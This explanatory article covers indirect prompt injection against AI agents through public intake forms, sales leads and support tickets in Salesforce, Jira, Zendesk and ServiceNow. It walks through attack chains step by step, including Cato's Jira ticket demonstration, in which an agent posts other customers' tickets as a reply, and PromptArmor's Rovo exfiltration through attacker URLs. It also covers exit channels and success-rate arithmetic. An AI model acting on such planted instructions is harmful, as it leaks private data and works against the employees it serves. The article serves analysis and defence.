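# Prompt injection through public web forms and helpdesk tickets

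## How a stranger's message reaches an employee's AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that will end up in the model's input, worded so that the model acts on it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, for example in a chatbot's message box. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the model will read later while working for someone else, such as a web page, shared document, email, support ticket or public web form entry. Tickets and public forms suit attackers well because companies offer them so that strangers can write in.

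For years only people read what came in. Now AI agents read it too. An agent is a language model that can call tools, and a tool is a function that the surrounding software offers the model, such as searching a customer database, changing a field or sending an email. The model doesn't run the function. It writes out the name of the tool and the inputs, ordinary software makes the call, and the result comes back to the model as more text to read. (Helpdesk vendors also use "agent" for human support staff, which makes some of their documentation confusing.)

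An intake form is a public web form whose entries a company saves as records in an internal system. Sales enquiries usually go to a CRM (customer relationship management system), a database of the company's customers, prospects and deals. Support requests go to a helpdesk queue, a list of tickets that staff or agents work through. Salesforce, a large CRM vendor whose AI agent platform is Agentforce, calls the record of a possible customer a "lead" and the record of a support request a "case".

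### One enquiry, from form to answer

Suppose the owner of a small bakery chain wants a price for six ovens and fills in the "contact sales" form on a manufacturer's website. The manufacturer chose the form's fields, but the bakery owner decides what to write in the free-text ones and doesn't need an account.

Pressing "submit" creates a record. In Salesforce, this feature is called Web-to-Lead. The company pastes generated HTML into its site, and each form entry becomes a lead, which assignment rules pass to a salesperson or a shared queue. An administrator may choose a default lead creator, the user listed as the creator of leads from the web, and Salesforce (2023) requires in its lead management guide that this user have the "Modify All Data" permission. The baker's text can therefore be stored under the name of one of the company's most powerful accounts. This gives the baker no access,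 but anyone who checked only the creator field would think a colleague had created the lead.

The next morning, a sales rep opens the agent's chat panel and asks who the baker is and what she wants. This is an ordinary question. In Salesforce's training exercise *Grant Access and Use the Agents*, the learner types "Tell me about Sofia Rodriguez" and reads the agent's summary of a contact record. The agent runs with the rep's permissions. Salesforce (2025) writes in its implementation guide that an employee-facing agent "runs in the context of the currently logged-in Salesforce user". A manager and a junior colleague can ask the same agent the same question and see different data, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*.

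To answer, the model calls a tool that fetches the lead. The software checks that the rep is allowed to see the lead, then returns it. The model's input now contains text from the rep, the baker, and the administrator who configured the agent.

The agent may only answer, or it may also make changes. In the same Salesforce exercise, the learner tells an agent to log a phone call against a deal and create a follow-up task due in three days, and the agent does both. An employee-facing agent makes those changes under the rep's permissions as well.

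If an attacker sent planted instructions (text written for the agent to follow) instead of the baker's message, every step would run as before. The permission checks cover whether the rep may see the lead and change a given record, but not who wrote the text that led to the change. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a Jira support ticket and describes the support engineer as a proxy for an attacker who never accesses the internal system directly.

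This is all an attacker needs to corrupt records, but stealing data also requires an exit channel, a route by which the data leaves. The agent might send the data in an email or post it in a comment on the attacker's own ticket. It might also produce an image link with the data in the web address, so that the employee's browser sends the data out when it requests the image. ForcedLeak, the September 2025 disclosure about Salesforce's lead form, described this last route.

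### When the agent comes from another company

The rep's agent can come from a different vendor than the one that stores the records. An MCP server is a program that lets agents use a service's functions through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, so one company's assistant can work inside another company's product. Atlassian, which sells the work tracker Jira and the helpdesk product Jira Service Management, released such a server in May 2025. With it, an employee can ask Claude or ChatGPT to search, summarise or create Jira tickets.

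Atlassian Community's *Govern external AI access with the Rovo MCP server* describes how an AI tool gets data through the server. The tool sends a request to the server, which checks that the company permits the tool and confirms what the user may see. The server then fetches the data and sends it back. By default, Atlassian limits the tool to the user's existing permissions. Administrators can also let tools connect with an API token, a stored credential meant for tools that run with no person present to give consent.

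As in the Salesforce example, the check concerns the user. Support staff are supposed to see tickets from outsiders, so such a ticket passes. In a note to customers about MCP, Atlassian warns that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and that a model can mistake a command embedded in a document or web page for the user's own. Among other things, it advises customers to give the AI as little access as possible and have a person approve any action that changes data.

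### The entrances, and which need a login

Salesforce has three main channels for outside messages. Web-to-Lead turns a form entry into a lead. Web-to-Case turns a support request submitted through a form into a case, and can collect up to 5,000 new cases a day, according to Salesforce's *Create Basic Service Channels*. Email-to-Case turns each message sent to a company's published support address into a case. A stranger can use all three without logging in, unless the company puts its web form behind a login. *Prompt Mines*, an account by the security company Zenity Labs of an attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant, treats the two support channels as the obvious way in. It says that companies often forget to require authentication for the web forms and that support addresses are usually easy to find.

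Salesforce offers reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from automated programs, and requires it by default on Web-to-Lead forms for customers who joined after the Winter '19 release. This reduces spam, but an attack may need only one message, and reCAPTCHA does little to stop a person from typing it by hand.

Jira Service Management is more closed by default. According to Atlassian's *How customer account settings impact space permissions*, a customer portal accepts requests without a login only if a site administrator has ticked a box allowing this and the service desk's administrator has set its channel access to "Open". Even then, the visitor must give an email address. Atlassian creates an account for that address, and the visitor needs to set a password to view the request later, but not to file it. Other settings admit only existing customers, or only those whom staff have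 added by name. If a site lets customers create their own accounts and the service desk is open to them, requiring a login is a small obstacle because a stranger can get one.

Jira tickets can arrive by email too. According to Atlassian's *How do customers send requests by email?*, the message becomes a work item (Jira's current name for a ticket) and joins a queue, a member of staff comments on it, and the customer receives an email containing the comment. If the sender had planted instructions in the message, a comment that contained internal data would reach them the same way.

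Zendesk, another helpdesk vendor, has a single global setting for who can file tickets. In open mode anyone can file one anonymously, according to Zendesk's *Can the help center remain publicly accessible*, while closed mode accepts tickets only from signed-in users whom the company has added. Open mode includes a CAPTCHA that customers cannot disable, but it does not cover the Web Widget, a contact form that companies embed in their own pages. A company can instead require registration, and Zendesk then holds each ticket until its sender has verified an email address, which proves little more than control of a mailbox. ServiceNow, whose software runs IT and customer service for large organisations, has a comparable email channel with an option to create cases for senders who are not yet in the system, according to its *Email to case*.

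### What sets the agent going

A planted record has no effect until something triggers an agent to read it. The trigger is either an employee's request, like the sales rep's question about the baker, or an automatic event, usually the record's arrival.

Vendors have been promoting automatic events as a newer way to start these agents. Until spring 2025, using a Salesforce agent often meant typing into a chat window. According to Salesforce's *Invoke Agentforce Agents with Apex and Flow* (2025), developers can now start any active agent from program code or from Flow, the company's no-code automation tool. In a worked example, Salesforce's *Our Hackathon win*, a flow runs as soon as a case is created or updated and hands the case to two agents. One of them looks for health or safeguarding concerns and opens a new record when it finds one. ServiceNow describes a triage agent that starts when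 a complaint record is created, then updates the record's fields and writes notes on it, with its tools set to run autonomously. Atlassian's *Create flows with Rovo in Jira automation* (Rovo is Atlassian's family of AI products) includes a sample rule that sends each new work item to a triage agent.

Agents that work on sales leads exchange more messages with outsiders. Salesforce's *Configure and Activate Your Lead Nurturing Agent* describes an agent that sends a prospect the first email, follows up if there is no reply, answers questions and assesses how promising the prospect is. If the prospect replies, the agent gauges their interest, sends a link for booking a meeting and copies in the human salesperson. So the stranger's text reaches the agent more than once, and the agent already has a working email account. ServiceNow's *Help nurture new leads agentic workflow* (2025) describes a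 similar system that can start when a lead is created or updated or when an email arrives. One of its agents analyses the latest messages and recommends what to do next.

Vendors were still moving in this direction in late 2026. *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* (Tredger, 2026) reported that Salesforce unveiled a set of ready-made agents at its September conference. They include Casey, which handles requests for help and is generally available, and Piper, which works on inbound sales prospects. On 2 December, Martech Notes reported a similar step by HubSpot, a rival CRM vendor, in *HubSpot Puts Inbound Agent Into Public Beta With Credit Based Lead Qualification* (2026).

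An agent that starts automatically, with no employee at the keyboard, often has its own permissions. Salesforce's *Turn On Your New Lead Nurturing Agent* shows that the lead nurturing agent has a Salesforce user record with permissions and a mailbox. In Atlassian's *How to configure the Use agent action*, the person who builds the automation chooses between "Requesting user", which gives the agent all of a user's access, and "Agent account", whose access an administrator sets. A separate account is safer only if somebody keeps its permissions narrow.

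In the same Atlassian instructions, the builder writes a prompt, which the software sends to the agent in the builder's name each time the automation runs. The prompt may include placeholders, and one of the sample prompts has one for the ticket's description. When the ticket came from outside, the stranger's text can then enter the prompt itself, without the agent having to fetch it with a tool. Atlassian leaves the agent's ability to create, edit and delete content off by default. Once someone turns it on, *Automate Rovo agents* says, the builder can let the agent act without a user confirming every action.

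The two triggers present different difficulties for an attacker. An employee may never make the request, or may word it in a way the attacker did not foresee, but an agent responding to one has an employee's access. An automatic event is dependable because the attacker triggers it by submitting the message, and the company's prompt is the same each time. However, the agent it starts may have only a few tools and a restricted account. The relative danger probably depends more on how the company configured the agent than on the trigger.

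Security researchers use "zero-click" for attacks in which the victim opens no malicious link or file. Zenity Labs calls its Einstein attack "0-click", although an employee first has to ask the assistant for the open cases and then ask what the first one is about. The label is defensible because asking such everyday questions is not careless. But it also covers attacks in which the ticket's arrival starts the agent and no employee does anything.

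## Why agents act on text written by outsiders

When the sales rep asks about the bakery owner's enquiry, the software joins the operator's configuration, the rep's question and the fetched lead into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model works by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Markers show where each part begins and what role it has, such as "user" for the rep's question or "tool" for the fetched lead. Developers train models to give the operator's configuration priority over the user, and the user priority over tool results. But the model learns this ranking only as a tendency, and nothing enforces it.

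Whether text sounds like a user can affect a model more than the label that marks its source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the model. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output. The classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the messages were user text.

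In a further test, an agent summarised web pages containing a command to upload a private file, and the researchers varied only the wording around the command. The command succeeded 2% of the time when the internal "user" signal was weakest and 70% when it was strongest. The wordings with the very strongest signals all stated that the text came from the user. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may distinguish the roles better.

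An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models harmless but conflicting instructions, such as two styles for naming a field. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23% to 63%. When an operator's instruction at the start conflicted with a later one, the Qwen models usually followed the later one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator's when they acted on either. An agent reads a fetched ticket after the operator's instructions and the employee's question, so with some models the order may favour instructions in the ticket.

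Using a keyword search, Laddha and colleagues found that under 3% of replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged. An employee might therefore never learn of the conflict. Real attacks differ somewhat, though, because planted instructions often ask for something extra. An agent can summarise a lead and also do what the lead's text asks, without having to choose.

Labels and warnings around untrusted text help, but they "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

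### The first account of indirect injection

When an application fetches documents for a model, anyone who can write one of those documents can give the model instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *Not what you've signed up for* and compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

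To test this, the researchers built mock assistants that could search, read and send email, and save notes, and fed them prepared content. In one demonstration, an email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the planted text to them. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its long-term notes, and reading them in a new session triggered the attack again. They also hid instructions in a web page that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, was reading. Bing Chat would end the conversation if a user typed certain prompts, but it accepted the same prompts when they came from the page.

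These demonstrations used 2023 models and didn't measure success rates. One attack, on the code completion tool GitHub Copilot, worked much less well when the planted text was part of a larger program. The paper's distinction between passive and active delivery is still useful. In passive delivery, the attacker publishes text and waits for a model to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, for instance by email. An intake form combines the two, because the attacker sends text to a chosen company, whose own database stores it until an agent looks it up.

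### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing information was lost.

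Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having one permission from the company and another from the user, with no way to state which it was using for a particular file. An agent reading a lead is in a similar position, since it has the rep's permissions while processing text from somebody who has none. Hardy also observed that the code for writing debugging output was correct until staff gave the compiler the extra permission. A contact form can likewise be harmless for years and become a way in for attackers when the company connects an agent to its CRM.

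Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file. This works because the compiler receives the user's choice of file as a separate input. A model, however, processes all its input together before writing a tool call, so a call to the CRM for a list of leads doesn't show whether the rep's question or the stranger's message prompted it.

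This is why David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The article recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent an agent that had read the baker's enquiry from even creating a follow-up task for the rep, since the baker can't create one. Designs that separate reading from acting try to restore some of the usefulness lost under such a rule.

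### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a rule of thumb in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: an attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The security company Snyk (2025) uses nearly the same list in its analysis of an attack through a Jira ticket, where a different tool supplied each of the three. A single product can also supply them all. In a separate post, Willison (2025) noted that Atlassian's MCP server could read a company's private data, read tickets from the public and post replies that the public could see.

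An agent that handles leads or tickets has the first two ingredients of the trifecta by design, because its job is to combine company records with messages from outside. Willison considers the third, a channel for sending data out, the easiest to remove in general, but it is harder to remove from an agent like Salesforce's lead nurturing agent, whose purpose is to write to strangers. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and an attacker can corrupt records without an exit channel.

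### How far the comparison with web flaws holds

The attack closely resembles stored cross-site scripting, a common website flaw. In the definition from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, an attacker submits a script, the website stores it as valid input, and a victim's browser later runs it. The script can then act as the victim on that site. PortSwigger's *Cross-site scripting (stored)* notes that the attacker needs no separate way of reaching the victim. The script may even arrive by email if a webmail program displays it.

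A variant called blind cross-site scripting is even closer. Acunetix's *How to Detect Blind XSS Vulnerabilities* gives the example of a contact or feedback page, where an attacker submits a script that runs when an administrator reviews the entries. Prompt injection through an intake form works the same way, except that an AI agent takes the place of the administrator's browser.

Cross-site scripting has a clean fix that prompt injection lacks. Browsers recognise script by certain characters, so a site can encode those characters and the browser will display the script as text. SQL injection, in which a form entry becomes part of a command to a database, is fixed just as cleanly by parameterised queries. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that language models have no comparable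 fix because they have no separate categories of data and instruction, "only ever 'next token'". An instruction to a model is an ordinary sentence, with no special characters to encode and endless ways to rephrase it.

According to the article, prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. OpenAI similarly wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

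Even a reliable fix takes a long time to spread. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection are decades old, but developers evidently still introduce them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks them first and second. David C says that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, thanks to better defaults. That may be true, since MITRE's list covers software in general and doesn't measure how many websites have each flaw.

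The NCSC argument is strongest when applied to the model itself. The software around the model can refuse a tool call no matter what the model writes, and David C recommends fixed limits of this kind. People have no enforced boundary between instructions and information either, which is one reason scams work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and sometimes deals with liars. The employer expects a few lies to succeed and caps the refunds. OpenAI also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person. The missing boundary is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will reduce the success rate of prompt injection to zero, but a poor basis for predicting how high the rate will be.

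### What intake forms give an attacker

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to hope that the right person's agent visits it, whereas a company with an intake form has asked for messages and intends to read them. The attacker can submit the form again in a few minutes under a new name.

Planted instructions can also take effect long after they are submitted. A lead that arrives in March may sit untouched until a rep prepares a campaign in May, and by then the company may have given its agent new tools. Each time an agent reads the record, the attack could succeed. Delay can also hurt the attacker, since the company may switch to a more resistant model or delete old leads.

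The attacker's main handicap is a lack of feedback, since a form usually shows the same thank-you message whatever happens afterwards. David C thinks attackers will probably have to refine their text and suggests watching for failed tool calls, which could reveal the early attempts. However, an attacker with a trial account for the product the target uses could practise there, and the target's logs would show only the finished version.

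### A ticket is also a legitimate request

Customers use support tickets to ask a company to resend an invoice, change a delivery address or cancel an order, so an agent that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be useless for support. By contrast, a website can disable every script submitted through a contact form without losing anything, because no honest customer needs to send one.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that most instructions an agent meets in outside material are harmless and often necessary, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Earlier tests rarely included harmless instructions, so a defence could score well by ignoring every instruction in outside material. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a prompt injection monitor that makes exceptions for such instructions. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, for example, the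 monitor should treat instructions in that email as harmless. This is sensible for a colleague's email, but in a helpdesk queue it could lead the monitor to treat an attack as harmless, because the employee has asked the agent to read the attacker's ticket.

Whether an agent should act on a request therefore depends on whether the sender is entitled to make it. A customer may ask about their own order, but no outsider may ask for a list of other customers' email addresses, however the ticket is worded. An agent that knew who was asking could refuse such a request with confidence, so the attacker's best strategy is to obscure who is asking, for instance by making the request appear to come from the employee.

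Other requests are hard to judge even when the sender is clear. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act if the approval is real but not if it is invented, and the email is the same in both cases.

To see whether existing filters could help, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that the user or company policy had authorised a reply. Two filters that Meta built to detect prompt injection told the emails apart about as well as guessing would. The test was hard for the filters because they look for suspicious wording and weren't given the user's instructions to the agent. But a filter that screens incoming tickets one by one would have the same difficulty.

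Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. If an honest request and an attack look identical to the agent, it must act on both with the same probability, q. It then carries out the attack with probability q and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − q. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

The proof doesn't establish how often such identical pairs occur, which depends on what the agent can check. Suppose a ticket asks the company to send invoices to a new address. An agent that has only the ticket can't tell a customer who has moved from a thief, but if it can require a login or send a confirmation to the old address, most thieves will fail the check. The paper's title therefore overstates its theorem, but the theorem applies to any company that lets an agent act on claims it can't check.

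### A worked example with invented numbers

Stealing data through a form takes several steps, and all of them have to succeed. Suppose an attacker submits a lead to the oven manufacturer, with planted instructions to send out other customers' email addresses. These probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic:

- An agent reads the lead: 0.5.
- The agent follows the instructions, if it reads them: 0.1.
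- The data is within the agent's reach, if it follows them: 0.8.
- An exit channel is open, if all of the above hold: 0.5.

The chance that one submission succeeds is the product, p = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Halving any one of the four numbers halves the result, and setting any one to zero makes the attack impossible. This is why Willison advises removing an ingredient completely.

If the attacker makes n independent submissions, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02, this passes 50% at 35 submissions. If better training makes the agent follow only 1% of the planted instructions it reads, instead of 10%, p falls to 0.002 and the attacker needs 347 submissions for an even chance. This helps, but a form that accepts thousands of entries a day can still take 347 more. For the same reason, Willison (2025)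 calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

But real attempts are not independent, because the agent's data access and the exit channel depend mostly on settings that stay the same from one submission to the next. Suppose 0.8 and 0.5 are the shares of companies with each vulnerable setting. Then 40% of companies are vulnerable (0.8 × 0.5), and each submission to those companies succeeds with probability 0.05 (0.5 × 0.1). The chance that at least one of n submissions succeeds at a randomly chosen company is 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^n).

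| Submissions | Chance of success if all steps are independent | Chance of success if settings stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 16% |
| 50 | 64% | 37% |
| 100 | 87% | 40% |

The second figure can never exceed 40%, because repeated submissions don't help against a company with no open exit. At a vulnerable company, at least one of 100 submissions would succeed more than 99% of the time. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger for companies with no open exit and understates it for vulnerable ones.

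Attackers can also improve their text, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything, and their ordinary emails got it to send one in 0.67% of cases. When they had another model write the emails, in three separate series of up to 15 attempts, the success rate was 96.7%. At the original rate, 45 independent attempts would have produced at least one success only about 26% of the time. The attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so trial and error was not the main reason for the increase. However, that model had the assistant's configuration and received feedback after every attempt, and someone filling in a contact form would normally have neither.

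Repetition can also work against the attacker. If a hundred strange enquiries arrive in a week, someone at the company might investigate, and the remaining submissions would then be much less likely to succeed.

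## Demonstrations with support tickets in Jira, Zendesk and ServiceNow

On 19 June 2025, about a month after Atlassian released its MCP server, the network security company Cato Networks published a demonstration of data theft through a support ticket. Waizel and colleagues filed the ticket in Jira Service Management as an outsider would. A support engineer then worked on it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which could read and change Jira records through the MCP server.

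MITRE also keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, and its entry on the demonstration is more specific than Cato's article about what the planted instructions asked for. Taking the two accounts together, the attack ran like this:

1. The outsider files a ticket on the company's support portal. The text asks for the details of all the other support tickets, posted as a reply to this one.
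2. The support engineer, doing ordinary work, asks Claude to help resolve the ticket.
3. Claude fetches the ticket through the server and follows the instructions in it.
4. Claude calls a tool to collect the other tickets. The engineer has permission to see them, so the server returns them.
5. Claude calls another tool to post what it has collected as a reply, and the outsider reads the reply on the portal.

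A support engineer might make any of these tool calls on a normal day, to check other tickets for a known problem or to reply to a customer. Atlassian had advertised the server as "keeping data secure and within permissioned boundaries", a phrase Willison quoted in his comments on the demonstration. The server did this in a narrow sense, because no call exceeded the engineer's permissions. The data still got out because replies to customers are among the few things employees write in a helpdesk that outsiders are meant to read.

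Data can leave through this channel without a web request or a server belonging to the attacker, so a company could lose data even if it stopped its agents from contacting unknown web addresses.

Waizel and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and name no outside victim, and PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI*, which reproduces the MITRE entry, lists the case as an exercise. MITRE's entry could still suggest that Cato attacked a real company, because it describes the target as a victim that the researchers identified by searching the web. The researchers did search Google for Atlassian service portals and concluded that attackers could target many of them, but they report no tests on those portals. Some may belong to companies that have never connected an agent to Jira.

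### How anonymous the attacker can be

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as "an anonymous external user", and Waizel and colleagues write that attackers can gain privileged access "without ever authenticating". Both descriptions are accurate for the MCP server and the internal side of Jira, which the attacker never logs in to. Whether the attacker has to log in to the portal depends on the company's settings.

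A portal can accept tickets without a login, but viewing one later requires a password, so an attacker needs a customer account to read the stolen tickets there. If Jira also emails the reply, the attacker may not need to return to the portal. But if the portal admits only customers whom staff have added, the attacker would first have to become a customer or take over a customer's account.

### What a single success shows

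Waizel and colleagues don't report a success rate, how many attempts they made, or whether other wordings failed. They also don't say which version of Claude Sonnet they used, although Anthropic had released several by then, or how many tickets came back. A large helpdesk holds more tickets than a model can read at once, so a request for all of them might return only the most recent ones, which would still be a serious leak.

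Without the number of attempts, a reader can't estimate how often the attack works. One successful attempt out of one would be compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100% (exact 95% confidence interval). If the researchers kept rewriting the ticket until one version worked, as is normal when preparing a demonstration, the result shows only that the final version's success rate is above zero. Cato showed that an attack can pass all four steps described in the invented oven manufacturer example, but not how likely it is to pass any of them.

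For a company deciding what to do, though, it matters more whether the engineer was asked to approve the agent's tool calls. Programs that connect a model to an MCP server can ask the user to approve each call, which would have given the engineer a chance to notice that a reply to one customer contained other customers' tickets. Waizel and colleagues don't say whether this happened, only that the engineer carried out the instructions "unknowingly". The agent may never have asked, or the engineer may have clicked "approve" without reading. A company can fix the first problem by changing a setting, but more approval requests would probably worsen a habit of approving without reading.

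Despite these gaps, the attack very likely worked. Greshake and colleagues had shown two years earlier that an assistant would follow instructions in an email, and Cato's version required only a model that can read tickets and write replies. A 2025 demonstration against the database service Supabase also used a support ticket to reach private data through a developer's agent. Waizel and colleagues present the problem as a pattern rather than a fault in one vendor's product, and they named it "Living off AI". The name echoes "living off the land", the security term for attacks that use tools already present in the victim's systems.

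Cato sells a product that monitors and restricts employees' use of AI tools, so it benefits when companies worry about this kind of attack. As a defence, it recommends a rule in that product that blocks MCP tool calls such as "create", "add" or "edit", or raises an alert when an agent makes one. Blocking these calls would have stopped the demonstration at its last step, but it would also prevent the agent from logging a bug or answering a customer, which are among the main reasons to connect an agent. An alert lets the work continue, but the attacker may already have the data by the time someone reads it.

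### The partner-portal scenario

Waizel and colleagues also describe a more destructive, hypothetical attack on a company that works with a partner through Jira Service Management. An attacker takes over the partner's email account and uses it to file a request for a product enhancement. When a product manager later answers using an AI reply template, the agent follows instructions planted in the request and adds a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake page of internal documentation. The next day, a quality assurance engineer follows the link, finds seemingly nothing useful and closes the page. In the background, malware reaches the engineer's computer and steals passwords, and the attacker starts to move through the company's network.

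The demonstration makes the first half of this story plausible, since an agent that can post one reply can probably post many comments. The comments would presumably appear under the product manager's name, so colleagues would trust the link more than one in an email from a stranger. But a comment that appears on every open issue at once is likely to attract attention.

The second half of the scenario depends on conventional hacking, which Cato's demonstration didn't test. Opening a web page doesn't normally install malware on an up-to-date computer, so the attacker would need a browser flaw or a way to persuade the engineer to run a program. The attacker also starts with a stolen account at a trusted partner, which is harder to get than access to a public portal. The scenario is still a useful example of an attack that doesn't require the agent to send data outside the company. Stopping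 agents from replying to customers would have blocked the attack in the demonstration, but the agent in this scenario could still write comments for employees to read.

### Atlassian's position

Atlassian's position is that customers choose to take on the risk. In its note on MCP, it calls using MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action". (An MCP client is the program on the user's side, such as Claude Desktop, that connects a model to a server.) Atlassian says it released its own server to give customers a trusted one to experiment with.

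The note lists four risks, with prompt injection first. The other three are a server that an attacker has built or taken over, a server whose owner makes harmful changes after customers have come to rely on it, and a tool or document with a name confusingly similar to that of a genuine one. None of these three played a part in Cato's demonstration, which used Atlassian's own server working as intended, so Atlassian's advice to vet the source of every tool would not have helped. Its advice to limit the agent's access and have a person approve changes might have stopped the attack, and logging the agent's actions would have helped the company discover it afterwards.

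The note warns about commands in documents and web pages but doesn't mention support tickets, so a helpdesk manager reading it could easily miss that the company's own queue carries the same risk. The note is undated and doesn't mention Cato, so it may not be a response to the demonstration. Infosecurity Magazine's article included no comment from Atlassian.

Willison, writing the same day, couldn't tell whether Atlassian had issued a fix, and he found it hard to see what the company could fix, because one server supplied the whole lethal trifecta. He recommended requiring a person to confirm any reply that an attacker might see before the server posts it. This rule is narrower than Cato's, because an agent could still create internal tickets and edit records by itself, and the engineer would have to check only the messages that leave the company.

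### What administrators can now switch off

Atlassian has since given administrators controls directly relevant to the attack. On a permissions page for the MCP server, they can allow or block reading, writing and searching separately, with different settings for Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's product for shared documents. According to Atlassian, changes take effect immediately, and an agent that tries to write when writing is blocked gets an "access denied" message.

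Blocking writing in Jira would prevent the final step of Cato's attack and still let the engineer ask for summaries. But the permission covers creating and modifying content in general, so an administrator can't use it to block only customer-visible replies, as Willison recommended. When an administrator allows writing, new functions of the same kind also become available to users without further review, unless the administrator changes that behaviour.

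Atlassian also lets administrators stop agents from reading chosen content through the server, even when the user has permission to see it. The block can apply to the whole organisation, a site, particular content or a classification level. A company could use it to keep agents away from its legal or personnel records. It would have been less useful against Cato's attack, because the stolen data were other support tickets, and blocking the entire support queue would also have stopped the agent from reading the ticket that the engineer wanted help with.

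This control applies when a user has authorised the AI tool through a login, but not when an unattended tool connects with an API token. It also covers only Atlassian's own MCP server, so it does not protect a company that has built its own for Jira.

If an attack succeeds, the audit log should contain traces of it. Atlassian records the tool name, action and user for every tool call made through the server. After an attack like Cato's, an investigator would see that the engineer's account collected many tickets and then posted a reply. If the agent connects with an API token, the log may list a shared technical account instead, making it harder to work out which employee's request triggered the agent.

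While adding these controls, Atlassian has also expanded what agents can do. It later announced new functions on the server specifically for Jira Service Management, including ones for alerts, on-call schedules and incident queues. Cato's demonstration hadn't needed them, since a support ticket is a Jira work item that the general Jira functions can already reach. According to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian embeds agents into Jira and embraces MCP for third-party integrations* (2026), in February 2026 the company began an open test of a feature for assigning Jira tasks to agents and opened its Rovo assistant to agents from other companies.

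### Rovo and the uploaded file

On 5 August 2026, the AI security company PromptArmor disclosed an attack on Rovo itself in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. In PromptArmor's account, a user who wants help organising a set of Jira tickets uploads a document that looks like a guide to managing a backlog but contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the user asked, then appends the text it finds to a web address belonging to the attacker and opens that address. The attacker's web server logs every requested address, including the ticket and document contents Rovo added.

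Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the address. If the user returned later, the chat showed the suggested ticket updates and no sign of the theft. PromptArmor traces the problem to the tool that Rovo uses to open web pages, which had no protection against opening an address that the agent had composed itself. Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for a whole organisation, but the attack still worked with search turned off because the setting did not remove the tool for opening search results.

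Rovo can still contact outside websites when web search is turned off, though an administrator would reasonably assume that the setting prevents this. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from web addresses in its answers. This could provide another way to get data out, but PromptArmor didn't demonstrate a complete attack using it.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026) disputes the label because the victim has to expose Rovo to the malicious content and then make a request. In this demonstration the victim also chose and uploaded the file, which is more user action than "zero-click" usually allows.

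PromptArmor's published attack on Rovo used an uploaded file, but PromptArmor states that the attack doesn't depend on where the instructions come from, and it names support tickets as another possible source. The claim is plausible because Rovo was already searching Jira tickets to answer the user's question. If an outsider had written one of those tickets, its text would have entered the model's input with the rest, and Rovo would have had the same tool for opening web addresses.

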